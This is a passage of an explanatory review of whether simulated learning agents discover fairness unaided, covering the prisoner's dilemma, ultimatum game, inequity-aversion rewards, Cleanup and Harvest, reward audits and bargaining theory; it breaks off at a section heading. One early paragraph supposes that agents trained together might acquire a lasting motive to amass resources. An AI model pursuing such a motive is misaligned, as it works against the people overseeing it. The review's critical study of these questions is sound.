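# Confounds in testing whether artificial agents discover fairness without being taught it

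## What the test asks, and the agents and games it uses

Researchers in machine learning, economics and evolutionary theory build simulated agents, have them play games with one another thousands or millions of times, and study the behavior they settle into. Sometimes the agents cooperate or split a resource equally, and the researchers report that fairness emerged. Fairness in this literature usually means that players with equal claims get equal shares, or that a player who could take everything leaves something for the other.

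Such reports raise the question of whether agents that have never encountered human moral language or behaviour would come to act fairly, or form a concept of fairness, because it is useful to them. A fair-looking result doesn't settle this, since the experimenter also writes the rules, sets the points and chooses the measurement. A designer who deducts points for unequal earnings has built fairness in directly, and a simulated village with gossip and punishment may teach it just as effectively. These are confounds, which are features of an experiment that could produce the result without the cause being tested.

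The condition about human language rules out the most capable agents, large language models, because they learn from text that people wrote, and people write a great deal about who deserves what. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) studies such models in the prisoner's dilemma, a standard two-player game. A language model that cooperates there may have worked out that cooperation benefits it, or it may be repeating what it read. Agents that learn from scratch, only by playing, are far weaker, but they have no human writing to copy.

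Some people are interested in this question because they hope to learn where human morality came from. *Morality as Cooperation Part I*, an essay on the theory that moral systems evolved because they helped social groups survive, claims that experiments with simple AI agents can address key questions about emergent morality. Others are interested because they worry about what motives AI systems will develop. *Multi-agent safety* argues that when developers train many agents together, the most interesting behaviour won't come directly from the reward. Agents rewarded for gathering food might learn to form coalitions, invent ways of communicating, or acquire a lasting motive to amass resources. If such a motive can arise this way, fairness might too.

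### Would unlike minds converge on fairness?

There is also a theoretical reason to expect artificial agents to discover fairness without being taught it. A natural abstraction is a concept that many different learning systems would form because it summarises the world efficiently. *Natural Abstractions*, a review and critique of the idea, states the hypothesis that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. If fairness is one of these, minds built very differently from ours should arrive at it.

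The idea comes from the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, whose essay *Alignment By Default* applies it to human values. Wentworth first uses the example of trees. A simulation of every molecule in a forest predicts everything the trees do, but nothing in it marks out which molecules make up a tree. In neural networks trained for prediction, however, a single neuron or a single direction in the network's internal activity responds to trees, across a range of architectures and datasets. Wentworth's explanation is that most of the detail in a tree is irrelevant to anything far away. Noise in the air wipes out any signal about the exact positions of the tree's molecules before it reaches an observer. Only a short summary survives, and a system with limited capacity does better to keep that summary and drop the rest.

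"Human" should be a natural abstraction for the same reason, and Wentworth expects values to be part of the summary of a human, roughly as branching patterns are part of the summary of a tree. Wentworth estimates a roughly 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction will end up with a simple internal encoding of human values. Given such an encoding, Wentworth, the main proponent of the hypothesis, estimates only a 10–20% chance that further training on human feedback would produce a system that actually pursues those values.

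The cleanest case is a box of gas, which Wentworth uses in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025). Every collision between molecules amplifies an observer's uncertainty about their motion, until only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume help to predict anything. An alien would arrive at the same three quantities. Nobody has a derivation like that for fairness. The nearest formal result, in Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025), gives conditions under which one agent can express its concepts in terms of another's. It assumes that both agents have learned about the same environment and make the same predictions.

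The main objection is to that assumption. A mind studying rocks, animals or even prehistoric people might not arrive at human values, though they may be easy to pick out in a record of modern humans going about their lives. You can't derive the concept of an organism from a description of a lifeless planet, or the concept of culture from a description of the biosphere. Each layer of the world brings new concepts that depend on the accidents of how the layer formed, so on this view a system can learn human values only from data about modern humans. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* makes a related point, that concepts such as love and humour depend on the architecture of the mind that has them.

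Defenders of the hypothesis reply that individual people also get most of their values from the culture around them, and that AI developers control what data their systems see. This reply works well for a system trained on human text. For agents trained without any, it counts against the hypothesis, because it implies that values come from the culture those agents lack.

Chess provides the best precedent for convergence without human examples. AlphaZero learned the game by self-play, training against copies of itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) found that many human chess concepts could be read from its trained network with good accuracy. But AlphaZero had the same board, rules and aim as human players, so the convergence may be largely due to the shared task. The convergence was also incomplete, since *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*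 (2023) found features in AlphaZero's games that human games don't contain.

Evidence from other networks has a similar limit. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, but image and language models learn from a world full of people and things people have made. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that two systems can also converge on a concept no human can interpret.

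Fairness looks like a better candidate than love or humour, since any group whose members want the same scarce things has to divide them somehow. That makes the test worth running, but it doesn't justify applying Wentworth's 70% to the agents in these games. His figure concerns systems that predict a world with humans in it, while these agents learn to earn points in a world without humans.

### The prisoner's dilemma, and two agents learning to play it

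The prisoner's dilemma is the game this research uses most. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two researchers persuaded two colleagues to play a game with this structure a hundred times in early 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners to explain the game to psychologists. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

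| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first player earns more by defecting whatever the second does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the second cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the second defects. The second player has the same incentive, so if both act selfishly they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. This makes the game a social dilemma, meaning that each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than cooperating, because alternating between 5 and 0 averages only 2.5.

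The agents that play such games usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which they adjust their behaviour by trial and error to gain more reward. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In most modern work the policy is a neural network, but a policy made of two numbers is enough to show how it works.

Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, put two very simple agents in exactly this game. Each agent keeps an estimate of how much cooperating is worth, $Q_C$, and how much defecting is worth, $Q_D$. After each round it updates the estimate for the action $a$ that it has just played:

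$$Q_a \leftarrow Q_a + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max(Q_C, Q_D) - Q_a\,]$$

Here $r$ is the points it won, $\alpha$ (the learning rate) sets how far one round can shift the estimate, and $\gamma$ (the discount factor) sets how much future points count. The policy turns the two estimates into a probability:

$$P(\text{cooperate}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(Q_D - Q_C)/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how often the agent tries the action that currently looks worse. Goll and colleagues mostly used $\alpha = 0.01$ and $T = 1$, and their most striking runs had $\gamma = 0.8$.

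Suppose all the estimates start at zero, so that each agent cooperates half the time, and in the first round one cooperates while the other defects. The cooperator wins nothing, so its estimate for cooperating stays at 0. The defector wins 5, so its estimate for defecting rises to 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, and its chance of cooperating next time falls from 50% to about 48.8%. A training run repeats this process a few million times. Neither agent's update uses what the other earned. Such agents are called independent learners because each has its own network (here, its own pair of estimates) and trains only on its own experience and reward.

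In one run, a pair of agents that began by cooperating 90% and 70% of the time moved to what looked like stable mutual cooperation, rather than straight to defection, and stayed there for about two million rounds before oscillating indefinitely. The long cooperation resulted from low starting estimates of what each action was worth. Against a partner who always cooperates, an agent's estimate for cooperating settles at 3 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 15. Defecting would earn a higher payoff, but an agent that almost never defects almost never corrects its estimate for defecting, which stays near its low starting value. When Goll and colleagues started the estimates at a high level, around 25, the long cooperative spells did not appear. An experimenter who chose the low start and stopped after a million rounds would have reported stable cooperation.

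Those agents have no memory, so they can't return a favour or punish a betrayal. With memory, selfish agents have a reason to cooperate. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, let each agent condition its choice on the previous round. One strategy that two such agents can sustain is "win-stay, lose-shift", in which each cooperates if both made the same choice last time and otherwise defects. For some payoffs and learning settings, the agents spent most of their time on cooperative strategies, with no reward except their own points. Earlier critics had suspected that such cooperation was an artefact of gradually reducing random exploration during training, so Meylahn and Schäfer kept exploration constant. However, *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) notes that learning agents frequently fail to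 reach cooperation in the repeated game, and finds that differences in how fast individuals learn can determine whether a population ends in defection or near-optimal cooperation.

Larger experiments replace the payoff table with a small simulated world. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained two independent learners, each with its own neural network, to collect apples worth one point each on a grid. An agent could also fire a beam at its rival, and two hits removed the rival temporarily. Hitting the rival earned nothing, so the extrinsic reward (the reward from the game itself) did not specify how agents should treat each other. Agents became aggressive where apples were scarce and left each other mostly alone where apples were plentiful.

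### The ultimatum game

The prisoner's dilemma is about cooperation. Researchers use the ultimatum game to study division more directly. Two players have a sum to share, say 10 coins. The proposer offers some of it to the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the sum as proposed. If the responder refuses, both get nothing.

The standard prediction is that self-interested players will split ten coins nine to one. The responder should accept one coin because it is better than none, and the proposer, knowing this, should offer only one. But people typically offer around 40–50% of the sum, and about half of responders reject offers below 20%, according to Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*. A responder who rejects one coin out of ten gives up that coin to stop the proposer from getting nine.

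The gap between prediction and behaviour makes the game attractive for testing artificial agents. If self-interested learners end up making offers close to those people make, they might seem to have discovered what people mean by fairness. Zheng and colleagues review studies in which agents that learn slowly and value future rewards move towards equal splits, and conclude that the agents' own incentives are enough to produce fairness.

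### What "fairness emerged" can mean

The phrase can make three quite different claims, and a good deal of confusion comes from proving one and announcing another.

Equal outcomes are the weakest evidence of fairness. Two agents that always defect in the prisoner's dilemma earn 1 each, which is equal but no moral achievement. Generous offers in the ultimatum game are ambiguous too. *Social preferences across different populations* (2017) observes that proposers may offer a lot because they want to be fair or because they fear rejection. The dictator game helps to separate these motives by removing the responder's power to refuse. People give less in it, though many still give something. For the learning agents, the mechanism that Zheng and colleagues describe plainly matches fear of rejection. Responders accept some immediate losses because refusing low offers forces proposers to raise them,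 and this hard bargaining happens to end near an even split.

A stronger claim is that the agents were disposed to treat others fairly. Leibo and colleagues point out that cooperativeness is a property of policies, and a single action can't show it. The claim depends on how an agent would act if it could treat others unfairly without consequence. Their apple gatherers seemed peaceful when food was abundant, but an agent with more apples than it can collect has no motive to attack. Agents with smaller networks were also less aggressive, apparently because aiming the beam used to attack is harder to learn than collecting apples. Neither kind of restraint shows much of a disposition to be fair. Cooperation can also depend on an agent's partners. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) trained agents to spread out over a set of landmarks, and found that each had developed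 a favourite. The agents coordinated badly when paired with newcomers that always went to one fixed spot.

The remaining claim is that the agents represented fairness itself, meaning that something inside the network tracks whether a division is fair across situations that otherwise look different. Researchers can look for human concepts in a network that learned without human examples, as they have with AlphaZero. But an agent with a concept of fairness could have any motive. A proposer might know very well what responders consider fair and use that knowledge to find the lowest offer they will accept. An agent that offers half every time, whatever the circumstances, needs no concept of fairness. The landmark agents are a real example of knowledge without good conduct, since their networks held explicit information about the other agents' intentions and they still did badly with strangers.

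The natural abstraction hypothesis is about representation and the safety worry is mostly about disposition, but much of the evidence is about outcomes. The modeller also often chooses the label. *A morality evolutionary game theory can model* describes a common method in which researchers look for conditions that lead a whole population to a strategy "antecedently defined as moral". A designer can supply the answer through the reward, the payoffs, the training set-up, the simulated world or the measure of fairness.

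## Checking that the reward does not already contain fairness

The most direct way to build fairness into an agent is to lower its reward whenever earnings are unequal. An agent that behaves fairly because of this penalty has not discovered fairness. A reader who sees only the final behaviour can easily miss the penalty, which may appear only in an equation in the methods section, apply only during training, or evolve through a process that the designer set up.

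A fairness term is usually an intrinsic reward, an extra reward or penalty that the designer adds to the game's own reward. The most common one comes from economics.

### A formula for disliking inequality

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published a model of people who will give up money to avoid unequal outcomes. The model assumes inequity aversion, a preference that lowers a player's utility when its payoff differs from other players' payoffs. If $r_i$ is what player $i$ earns in a game with $N$ players, its utility is

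$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i\,\text{behind}_i - \beta_i\,\text{ahead}_i$$

where the two gaps are

$$\text{behind}_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{r_j > r_i}(r_j - r_i), \qquad \text{ahead}_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{r_j < r_i}(r_i - r_j)$$

The first term of $U_i$ is the player's own earnings. The second is a penalty for having less than others. It is the sum of how far ahead each richer player is, divided by the number of other players and multiplied by $\alpha$ (not the learning rate). The third does the same for having more than others, with weight $\beta$. A player who earns 4 while two others earn 6 and 1 is behind one of them by 2 and ahead of the other by 3, so its utility is $4 - \alpha - 1.5\beta$. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes the two penalties as simple models of envy and guilt.

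Guilt alone is enough to change the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who defects on a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. The defector is then 5 points ahead, so its utility is $5 - 5\beta$. Cooperating would have given it 3. Cooperation is therefore the better reply to a cooperator once $5 - 5\beta < 3$, which means $\beta > 0.4$. Above that value mutual cooperation is stable, and the agents have discovered nothing. The designer has replaced the prisoner's dilemma with an easier game. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the agents are really playing this one:

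| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | −5, 2.5 |
| **First player defects** | 2.5, −5 | 1, 1 |

Mutual defection is also still stable, because a player who cooperates with a defector falls from 1 to −5. Envy makes it harder to escape. With $\beta = 0.5$ and no envy, cooperating is worthwhile if the partner cooperates more than two thirds of the time. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 raises that threshold to about 92%. So an experiment can fail to produce fairness even when the designer has put it in the reward.

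Other fairness terms have thresholds too. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, give each of two agents the logarithm of its own payoff plus $w$ times the logarithm of the other's. The logarithm falls steeply near zero, so an agent loses a lot by leaving its partner with almost nothing. Mutual cooperation becomes stable when

$$w > \frac{\log T - \log R}{\log R - \log S}$$

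where $T$ is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, $R$ the payoff for mutual cooperation and $S$ the payoff for cooperating with a defector. Zero has no logarithm, so the payoffs above need a point added to each. That gives $T = 6$, $R = 4$ and $S = 1$, and a threshold of about 0.29. Xu and colleagues are openly engineering fairness, and their derivation is useful to a sceptic as well, since it shows in advance how much of the cooperation the reward already explains.

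### The version for simulated worlds

Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares final payoffs. In a simulated world one agent might eat an apple now and another might eat one twenty steps later, so a comparison at any single moment would be nearly meaningless. Hughes and colleagues instead give each agent $j$ a running total that fades over time:

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here $r_j^t$ is what the agent earns at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\lambda$ controls how quickly old earnings fade. The reward that agent $i$ learns from at each step is then

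$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \alpha_i\,\text{behind}_i^t - \beta_i\,\text{ahead}_i^t$$

The two gaps have the same formulas as before, except that they compare the running totals $e$ instead of the payoffs $r$.

The agents also observe everyone's running total at every step, so the designer has given them both this information and an incentive to use it.

A small guilt weight can have a large effect in this version because the penalty applies again at every step until the agent's lead fades. In a search over different values, Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a much smaller guilt weight than the 0.4 needed in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the totals shrink by 2.5% per step, and one of five agents eats an apple while the others eat nothing. It is one apple ahead of all four, so guilt reduces its reward by 0.05 points at once, slightly less at the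 next step, and so on. Before any discounting of later steps, these penalties add up to 0.05 × 40 = 2 points, compared with the 1 point the agent got for the apple.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested these agents in two games that many later studies have reused. Five agents move around a grid, each seeing only a 15 × 15 window around itself and learning from its own experience. An apple is worth 1 point. Agents can also fine each other with a beam that takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target.

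In Cleanup, apples grow in a field while waste builds up in a separate river. The waste slows the growth of apples, and above a certain level no apples grow at all. The game starts just above that level, so no agent can earn anything until at least one of them cleans the river. Cleaning earns nothing, and an agent can't pick apples while it is at the river, so each agent does better by staying in the field while the others clean.

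The difficulty in Harvest is restraint in picking apples, rather than cleaning. An apple regrows with a probability of 5% per step if three or more apples remain nearby, 2% if two remain, 0.5% if one remains and zero if none remain. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but a group that strips a patch bare loses it for the rest of the 1,000-step episode.

Agents that learned only from the game's own points failed to find a good collective outcome in either game. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents did much better. Two agents in the group consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected many apples. All five had to be guilty, because selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones. Envy didn't help in Cleanup. In Harvest, five guilty agents did only slightly better than selfish ones, but one envious agent among five was enough to preserve the apples, because it fined the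 agents that took too many. This was a very inefficient way to cooperate, since the fines destroyed a large part of what the group earned.

To find out why the penalties worked, Hughes and colleagues delayed them. The guilty agents in Cleanup and the envious agents in Harvest still received the same kind of penalty, but the benefit disappeared. The penalties had worked because they were immediate. Selfish agents in these games have trouble learning that what they do now will hurt them much later. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch gets its point immediately but suffers the loss hundreds of steps later, mixed up with the effects of everything else it has done. A fairness penalty that arrives at the moment of the offence gives the agent a goal that the game doesn't contain, and its timing also accounts for much of what the agent learns about the later harm.

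The resulting behaviour can also be convincing in a simulated version of the dictator game. One agent has all the apples and can press a button that sends its uneaten ones to an agent in another room, which has no way to retaliate. Selfish agents didn't press the button, but guilty agents pressed it significantly more often, although they could only lose apples by pressing it. This rules out fear of rejection as the motive, but the test can't distinguish an agent that discovered generosity from one whose designer penalised it for being ahead.

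Hughes and colleagues claimed that fairness preferences, of a kind economists had already attributed to people, help groups of learning agents cooperate. They did not claim that their agents invented fairness, and wrote that it "remains to be seen whether emergent inequity-aversion can be obtained" by evolving such agents. Although the agents had read no human moral language, their reward included two economists' formula for a human moral sentiment, aversion to inequity.

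The benefit isn't guaranteed either. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained inequity-averse agents again with a different learning algorithm. In Cleanup, groups of five collected an average of 964 apples per episode, compared with 248 for agents with no social term. But when the guilt penalty was strong, the agents stopped eating, so they were perfectly equal but had no apples. In a seven-agent version of Harvest, the average result was −1,935 points, which only the beam can produce. Results varied enormously between runs, though. The penalties can also fail when agents have unequal opportunities, a problem that *Fairness over Equality* (2026) tries to correct.

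### Sharing rewards only during training

A reader who knows the formula for a fairness term can recognize it in a paper, but a social reward that the designer removes before the test is harder to spot.

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, trained agents that shared rewards in proportions that changed at random every episode. An agent might receive two thirds of its own points plus a third of its partner's in one episode, and only its own in the next. Each agent saw a noisy version of these proportions, with the amount of noise differing between agents, so an agent often couldn't tell whether it was playing with a friend. For the test, Baker removed the sharing and the noise, so the agents played the original game.

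In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these agents cooperated with each other and defected more against an opponent that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Baker hadn't written a rule for this reciprocity. In a three-player version, some agents also treated a stranger according to how they had seen it treat others, though not reliably.

The incentive to cooperate did come from Baker, and simple arithmetic shows how strong it was. In this version of the game, mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 0, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator loses 2. If an agent receives a share $w$ of its partner's points and $1 - w$ of its own, defecting on a cooperator is worth

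$$4(1-w) - 2w = 4 - 6w$$

while cooperating is worth 2. Cooperating is better once $w$ is above one third, and the same threshold applies against a defector. Under Baker's sampling rules, two agents share rewards in half of the episodes, and $w$ is above one third in three quarters of those. So in about three episodes out of eight, an agent did best by cooperating whatever its partner did.

The agents still had to learn when to cooperate, and whether they did depended on the training. They ended up always defecting when both received identical noisy information, and reciprocity never appeared when they shared rewards equally and without noise. These results suggest that the agents had learned to work out what kind of partner they had from its behaviour. In Cleanup and Harvest, however, Baker found that the noise was unimportant and that random sharing was enough to produce cooperation. The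 simplest explanation for this is that the agents kept habits they had formed when they were rewarded for other agents' apples.

### Letting evolution write the reward

A designer might try to avoid the problem by letting the intrinsic reward evolve, as Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) did in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, using the games Cleanup and Harvest. Each agent's intrinsic reward came from a neural network with two hidden units. The network took in running totals of all five players' rewards, which faded over time, and put out a bonus or penalty. Over many generations, the program copied and mutated the weights of successful networks.

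The result depended on how a reward network's success was defined. In one arrangement, each agent had its own reward network, agents met at random, and a network succeeded if its agent earned a lot. These agents did no better in Cleanup than agents without a reward network, and only moderately better in Harvest. Wang and colleagues conclude that the networks tended to evolve selfishly. In the other arrangement, all five players in a game shared one reward network, which succeeded if the group as a whole earned a lot. These groups did about as well as groups that used the hand-written formula.

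Grouping cooperative agents together also worked, but only when combined with reward networks. The experimenters had to define cooperativeness themselves. In Cleanup, they ranked agents by how much time they had spent cleaning.

The designers chose to feed other agents' rewards into the network, to give a whole group the same network, and to select for the group's total. Evolution found the weights, which differed between the two games. Wang and colleagues interpret the Cleanup network as simply making other agents' rewards rewarding. The Harvest network had two large weights of opposite sign, which they suggest helped to prevent overharvesting. These results tell us something about which preferences help which groups. They also partly answer the question that the 2018 study left open, in a way that isn't encouraging for spontaneous fairness. Concern for others evolved when selection rewarded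 group success, and in Cleanup selecting randomly matched individuals for their own success brought no improvement.

### Moral rewards and matching measures

Some studies write morality into the reward quite openly. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of simple agents for 10,000 rounds of games including the prisoner's dilemma, and replaced the game's points with rewards based on moral theories. Utilitarian agents received the sum of both players' points. Agents following a duty lost 5 points for defecting on a partner that had just cooperated. Kind agents gained 5 points whenever they cooperated. The reward for equality was

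$$1 - \frac{|r_1 - r_2|}{r_1 + r_2}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two players' points in that round. It equals 1 when both earn the same and falls as the gap widens.

Tennant and colleagues measured equality by adding up the equality agent's reward expression over all the rounds, and they state that the reward and the measure are identical. A high score for an equality agent therefore shows only that it learned what it was rewarded for.

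When two equality agents played each other in the prisoner's dilemma, they ended in mutual defection in half of the runs. This is partly because the formula gives a perfect 1 for equality both to mutual cooperation, which pays 3 each, and to mutual defection, which pays 2 each. Much longer training slowly led to cooperation, but in the standard runs the kind, dutiful and utilitarian agents produced more equality than the agents trained for it. The designers had supplied the values, so the experiments tested how agents with different values would treat each other. Selfish agents, for example, learned to exploit the kind, dutiful and utilitarian ones in every run of the prisoner's dilemma.

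Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, add fairness to the ultimatum game as a second objective. A proposer offers 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the sum, and a responder chooses the lowest of these offers that it will accept. Each agent keeps two sets of estimates. One predicts the money that an action will bring, and the other predicts a bonus that both agents receive whenever their payoffs are equal. The agent chooses according to

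$$\hat{Q} = (1-\omega)\,Q_{\text{money}} + \omega\, Q_{\text{fairness}}$$

where $\omega$ is the weight on fairness. As the weight and the bonus increase, nearly all proposers come to offer half. The designers supplied that preference. The agents did learn something less obvious: at moderate weights, responders became more willing to accept low offers, even though proposers now rarely made them. The bonus has the same flaw as the equality reward, because a refused offer leaves both players with nothing and therefore counts as fair. When fairness is all that matters, responders choose the three thresholds about equally often, including one so high that it rejects an even split.

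### Agents that estimate how others are doing

Most of the social rewards described so far depend on what other agents actually earned. Mohamed and colleagues' agents look more self-taught because, during training, each agent could see what the others observed and did but not what they earned. Each agent learned to predict its own reward from its own experience, then used those predictions to estimate what it would have earned in the others' place.

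They draw a useful distinction from psychology between cognitive empathy, which means estimating how someone else is doing, and motivational empathy, which means caring about it. Their agents learned cognitive empathy, but the designers supplied the motivational empathy by feeding the agents' estimates into the standard envy and guilt penalties or into one of two other social terms.

The best inequity-averse version also credited each agent with the rewards it could expect soon, so that an agent cleaning the river did not look poor just before its apples grew. In Cleanup, these agents together collected 1,353 apples per episode. Each took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. The poorest got about 252 apples, compared with about 5 for the poorest among agents without a social term. This looks more like fairness than most results in the field, since the agents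 shared the work as well as the apples, but their reward penalized them for being ahead or behind.

### The reward audit

Researchers can check for all of these cases by listing everything that shapes the agents' learning, deleting every term that refers to another agent, training new agents from scratch, and seeing whether the fair behaviour still appears.

Writing out the full training signal means looking beyond the reward function. In one of the systems that Mohamed and colleagues built, each agent's reward is only its own points, but the other agents' estimated outcomes enter the coefficient that determines how strongly training reinforces each action. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) also changes the signal after the reward, replacing the agent's own long-run return with a mixture of everyone's returns.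 Someone who checked only each agent's reward would miss both. Mohamed and colleagues provide a good model for an audit, a table that lists the reward each type of agent learns from and the coefficient that weights its updates.

That table needs an extra row for selection. In the evolutionary experiments, fitness based on the group's total was as much a part of the training signal as any bonus. Experimenters also select by hand when they try many settings and report the best. Mohamed and colleagues compared 108 settings for five agents in Cleanup. They picked the best setting once by total apples and once by Nash welfare, a score that is higher when agents divide the same total more equally. They then retrained the chosen settings from new random starting points. This guards against lucky runs but doesn't remove the effect of choosing a setting because it was fair. For their fairest agents,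 both criteria picked the same setting. But if a study searches only for the fairest setting and then reports that fairness emerged, part of that result comes from the selection.

Deleting only the reward terms that mention another agent can also leave a moral judgement in place. The kind agents in the moral-reward study received 5 points for cooperating. That term mentions only the agent's own action, but the designer made a moral judgement in choosing which action to reward. It is safer to delete everything except the game's own rewards. The fining beam stays under this rule because it is part of the game, so it needs a separate check.

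The experimenter has to retrain the agents from scratch without the social term. Switching it off only at the test isn't enough, because Baker's agents kept cooperating after their rewards became selfish. The experimenter should also search for good settings again, since settings that suit agents with a fairness penalty may be poor for agents without one. If the original agents had a scoreboard, it is also worth doing one run that keeps the scoreboard and removes only the penalty, so that agents could compare earnings but their reward wouldn't depend on the comparison.

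Removing a term also changes the size of the rewards, which can change how agents learn. Mohamed and colleagues controlled for this by testing agents whose added term used only their own running total. In Harvest, these agents had the highest Nash welfare of any type tested, 42 compared with 30 for agents with no added term, and their poorest agent earned more than the poorest agent of any other type. Without that control, a study could have attributed an improvement to a social preference when it came from rescaling the agent's own reward.

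Most of these studies already contain the crucial comparison, usually as a baseline:

| Study | What to delete | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Envy and guilt penalties | No good collective outcome in Cleanup or Harvest |
| Baker | Reward sharing during training | Agents always defect in the prisoner's dilemma |
| Wang and colleagues | Evolved reward network | 0 points in Cleanup; 400 in Harvest, where agents pick as fast as they can |
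| Tennant and colleagues | Moral reward, with the game's points restored | Agents always defect in the prisoner's dilemma |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Social term | 248 apples in Cleanup, down from 1,353 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Bonus for equal payoffs | About 85% of choices are still the even split |

In the first five rows, most or all of the cooperation disappears when the social term is removed, so the successful runs are not evidence that agents discover fairness unaided. Selfish agents might still be able to learn to cooperate in those games, because the delayed-penalty test suggests that part of their difficulty is connecting actions with distant consequences.

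The ultimatum game is the exception, because proposers still offer half about 85% of the time when $\omega$ is zero and the agents are rewarded only for money. The bonus therefore accounts for at most the remaining 15 percentage points. Something else in the experiment must produce the 85%, and the list of offers is an obvious candidate, since an even split is one of only three choices.

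## Choosing payoffs and options that do not favour the equal split

The game can produce equal splits even when the reward contains no fairness term. Identical selfish players have good reasons to split evenly, and a short list of permitted offers can make half the easiest offer to settle on.

### Why identical players tell us little

Suppose two players can divide 100 units if they agree on how to do it. Each has an outside option, which is what it receives if bargaining fails. The mathematician John Nash proposed that self-interested players will choose the division with the largest product of gains over these outside options:

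$$\max_{x_1 + x_2 = 100} (x_1 - d_1)(x_2 - d_2)$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the shares, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the outside options. The two gains always add up to $100 - d_1 - d_2$, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. So each player gets its outside option plus half of whatever remains, which gives the first player

$$x_1 = 50 + \frac{d_1 - d_2}{2}$$

If both outside options are 0, the split is 50/50. If the first player gets 20 when bargaining fails and the second gets nothing, the split is 60/40. Each player then gains 40 over their outside option, and the product of the gains is 1,600. An even split would give gains of 30 and 50, with a product of 1,500.

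An experimenter learns almost nothing about fairness from a 50/50 split in the first game, because selfish bargaining leads to the same split. Only the second game separates equality from bargaining power. There, the first player's better fallback should earn it 10 units more than an equal split would, so a 50/50 result would be surprising.

*Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) lists the four conditions from which Nash derived the solution. No other agreement can make one player better off without making another worse off. The agreement must not depend on the units of anyone's payoff, or on options that the players would not have chosen. The fourth condition, symmetry, requires that players in identical positions get identical shares. In a game between identical players, the equal split is therefore an assumption of the theory, and players with no interest in fairness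 satisfy it.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) observes that the designer of a learning experiment has to specify what each agent gets if cooperation fails (its outside option), but usually leaves this implicit. In the standard ultimatum game, it is zero for both players. A player should receive its 20 units automatically whenever a deal fails. If it has to walk away to collect them, its threat to leave is not credible, because it would not give up a 50-unit share for 20. Bargaining theory then again predicts an even split, a result economists call the outside option principle.

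Patience is another source of bargaining power. In a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two players take turns making offers until one accepts, and delay makes the prize worth less to both. If the discount factors are $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the player who proposes first gets

$$\frac{1-\delta_2}{1-\delta_1\delta_2}$$

of the total, according to the statement of the theorem in *Information Bargaining* (2025). With both discount factors at 0.9 that is 53%, and with both at 0.99 it is just over 50%. If the second player's discount factor drops to 0.8 while the first player's stays at 0.9, the first player gets 71%. An experimenter who gives both learners the same high discount factor, perhaps only because it is the default, has chosen the conditions in which selfish players split almost evenly.

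The shape of the players' utility functions also affects whether the equal split is favoured. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) points out that half is the Nash solution when both players have the same utility function, but not when their utilities differ. In its model of the ultimatum game, swapping the values of one utility parameter between the players changes the first player's share of 1,000 units from about 151 to about 894.

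Identical learners do not always end up with equal shares. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (2024) gives conditions under which a learning algorithm settles on an unequal split in a bargaining game with a limited number of rounds, even though it had no unequal data to learn from. An even split between identical agents is therefore informative, but it fits selfish bargaining as well as it fits fairness.

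### Three permitted offers

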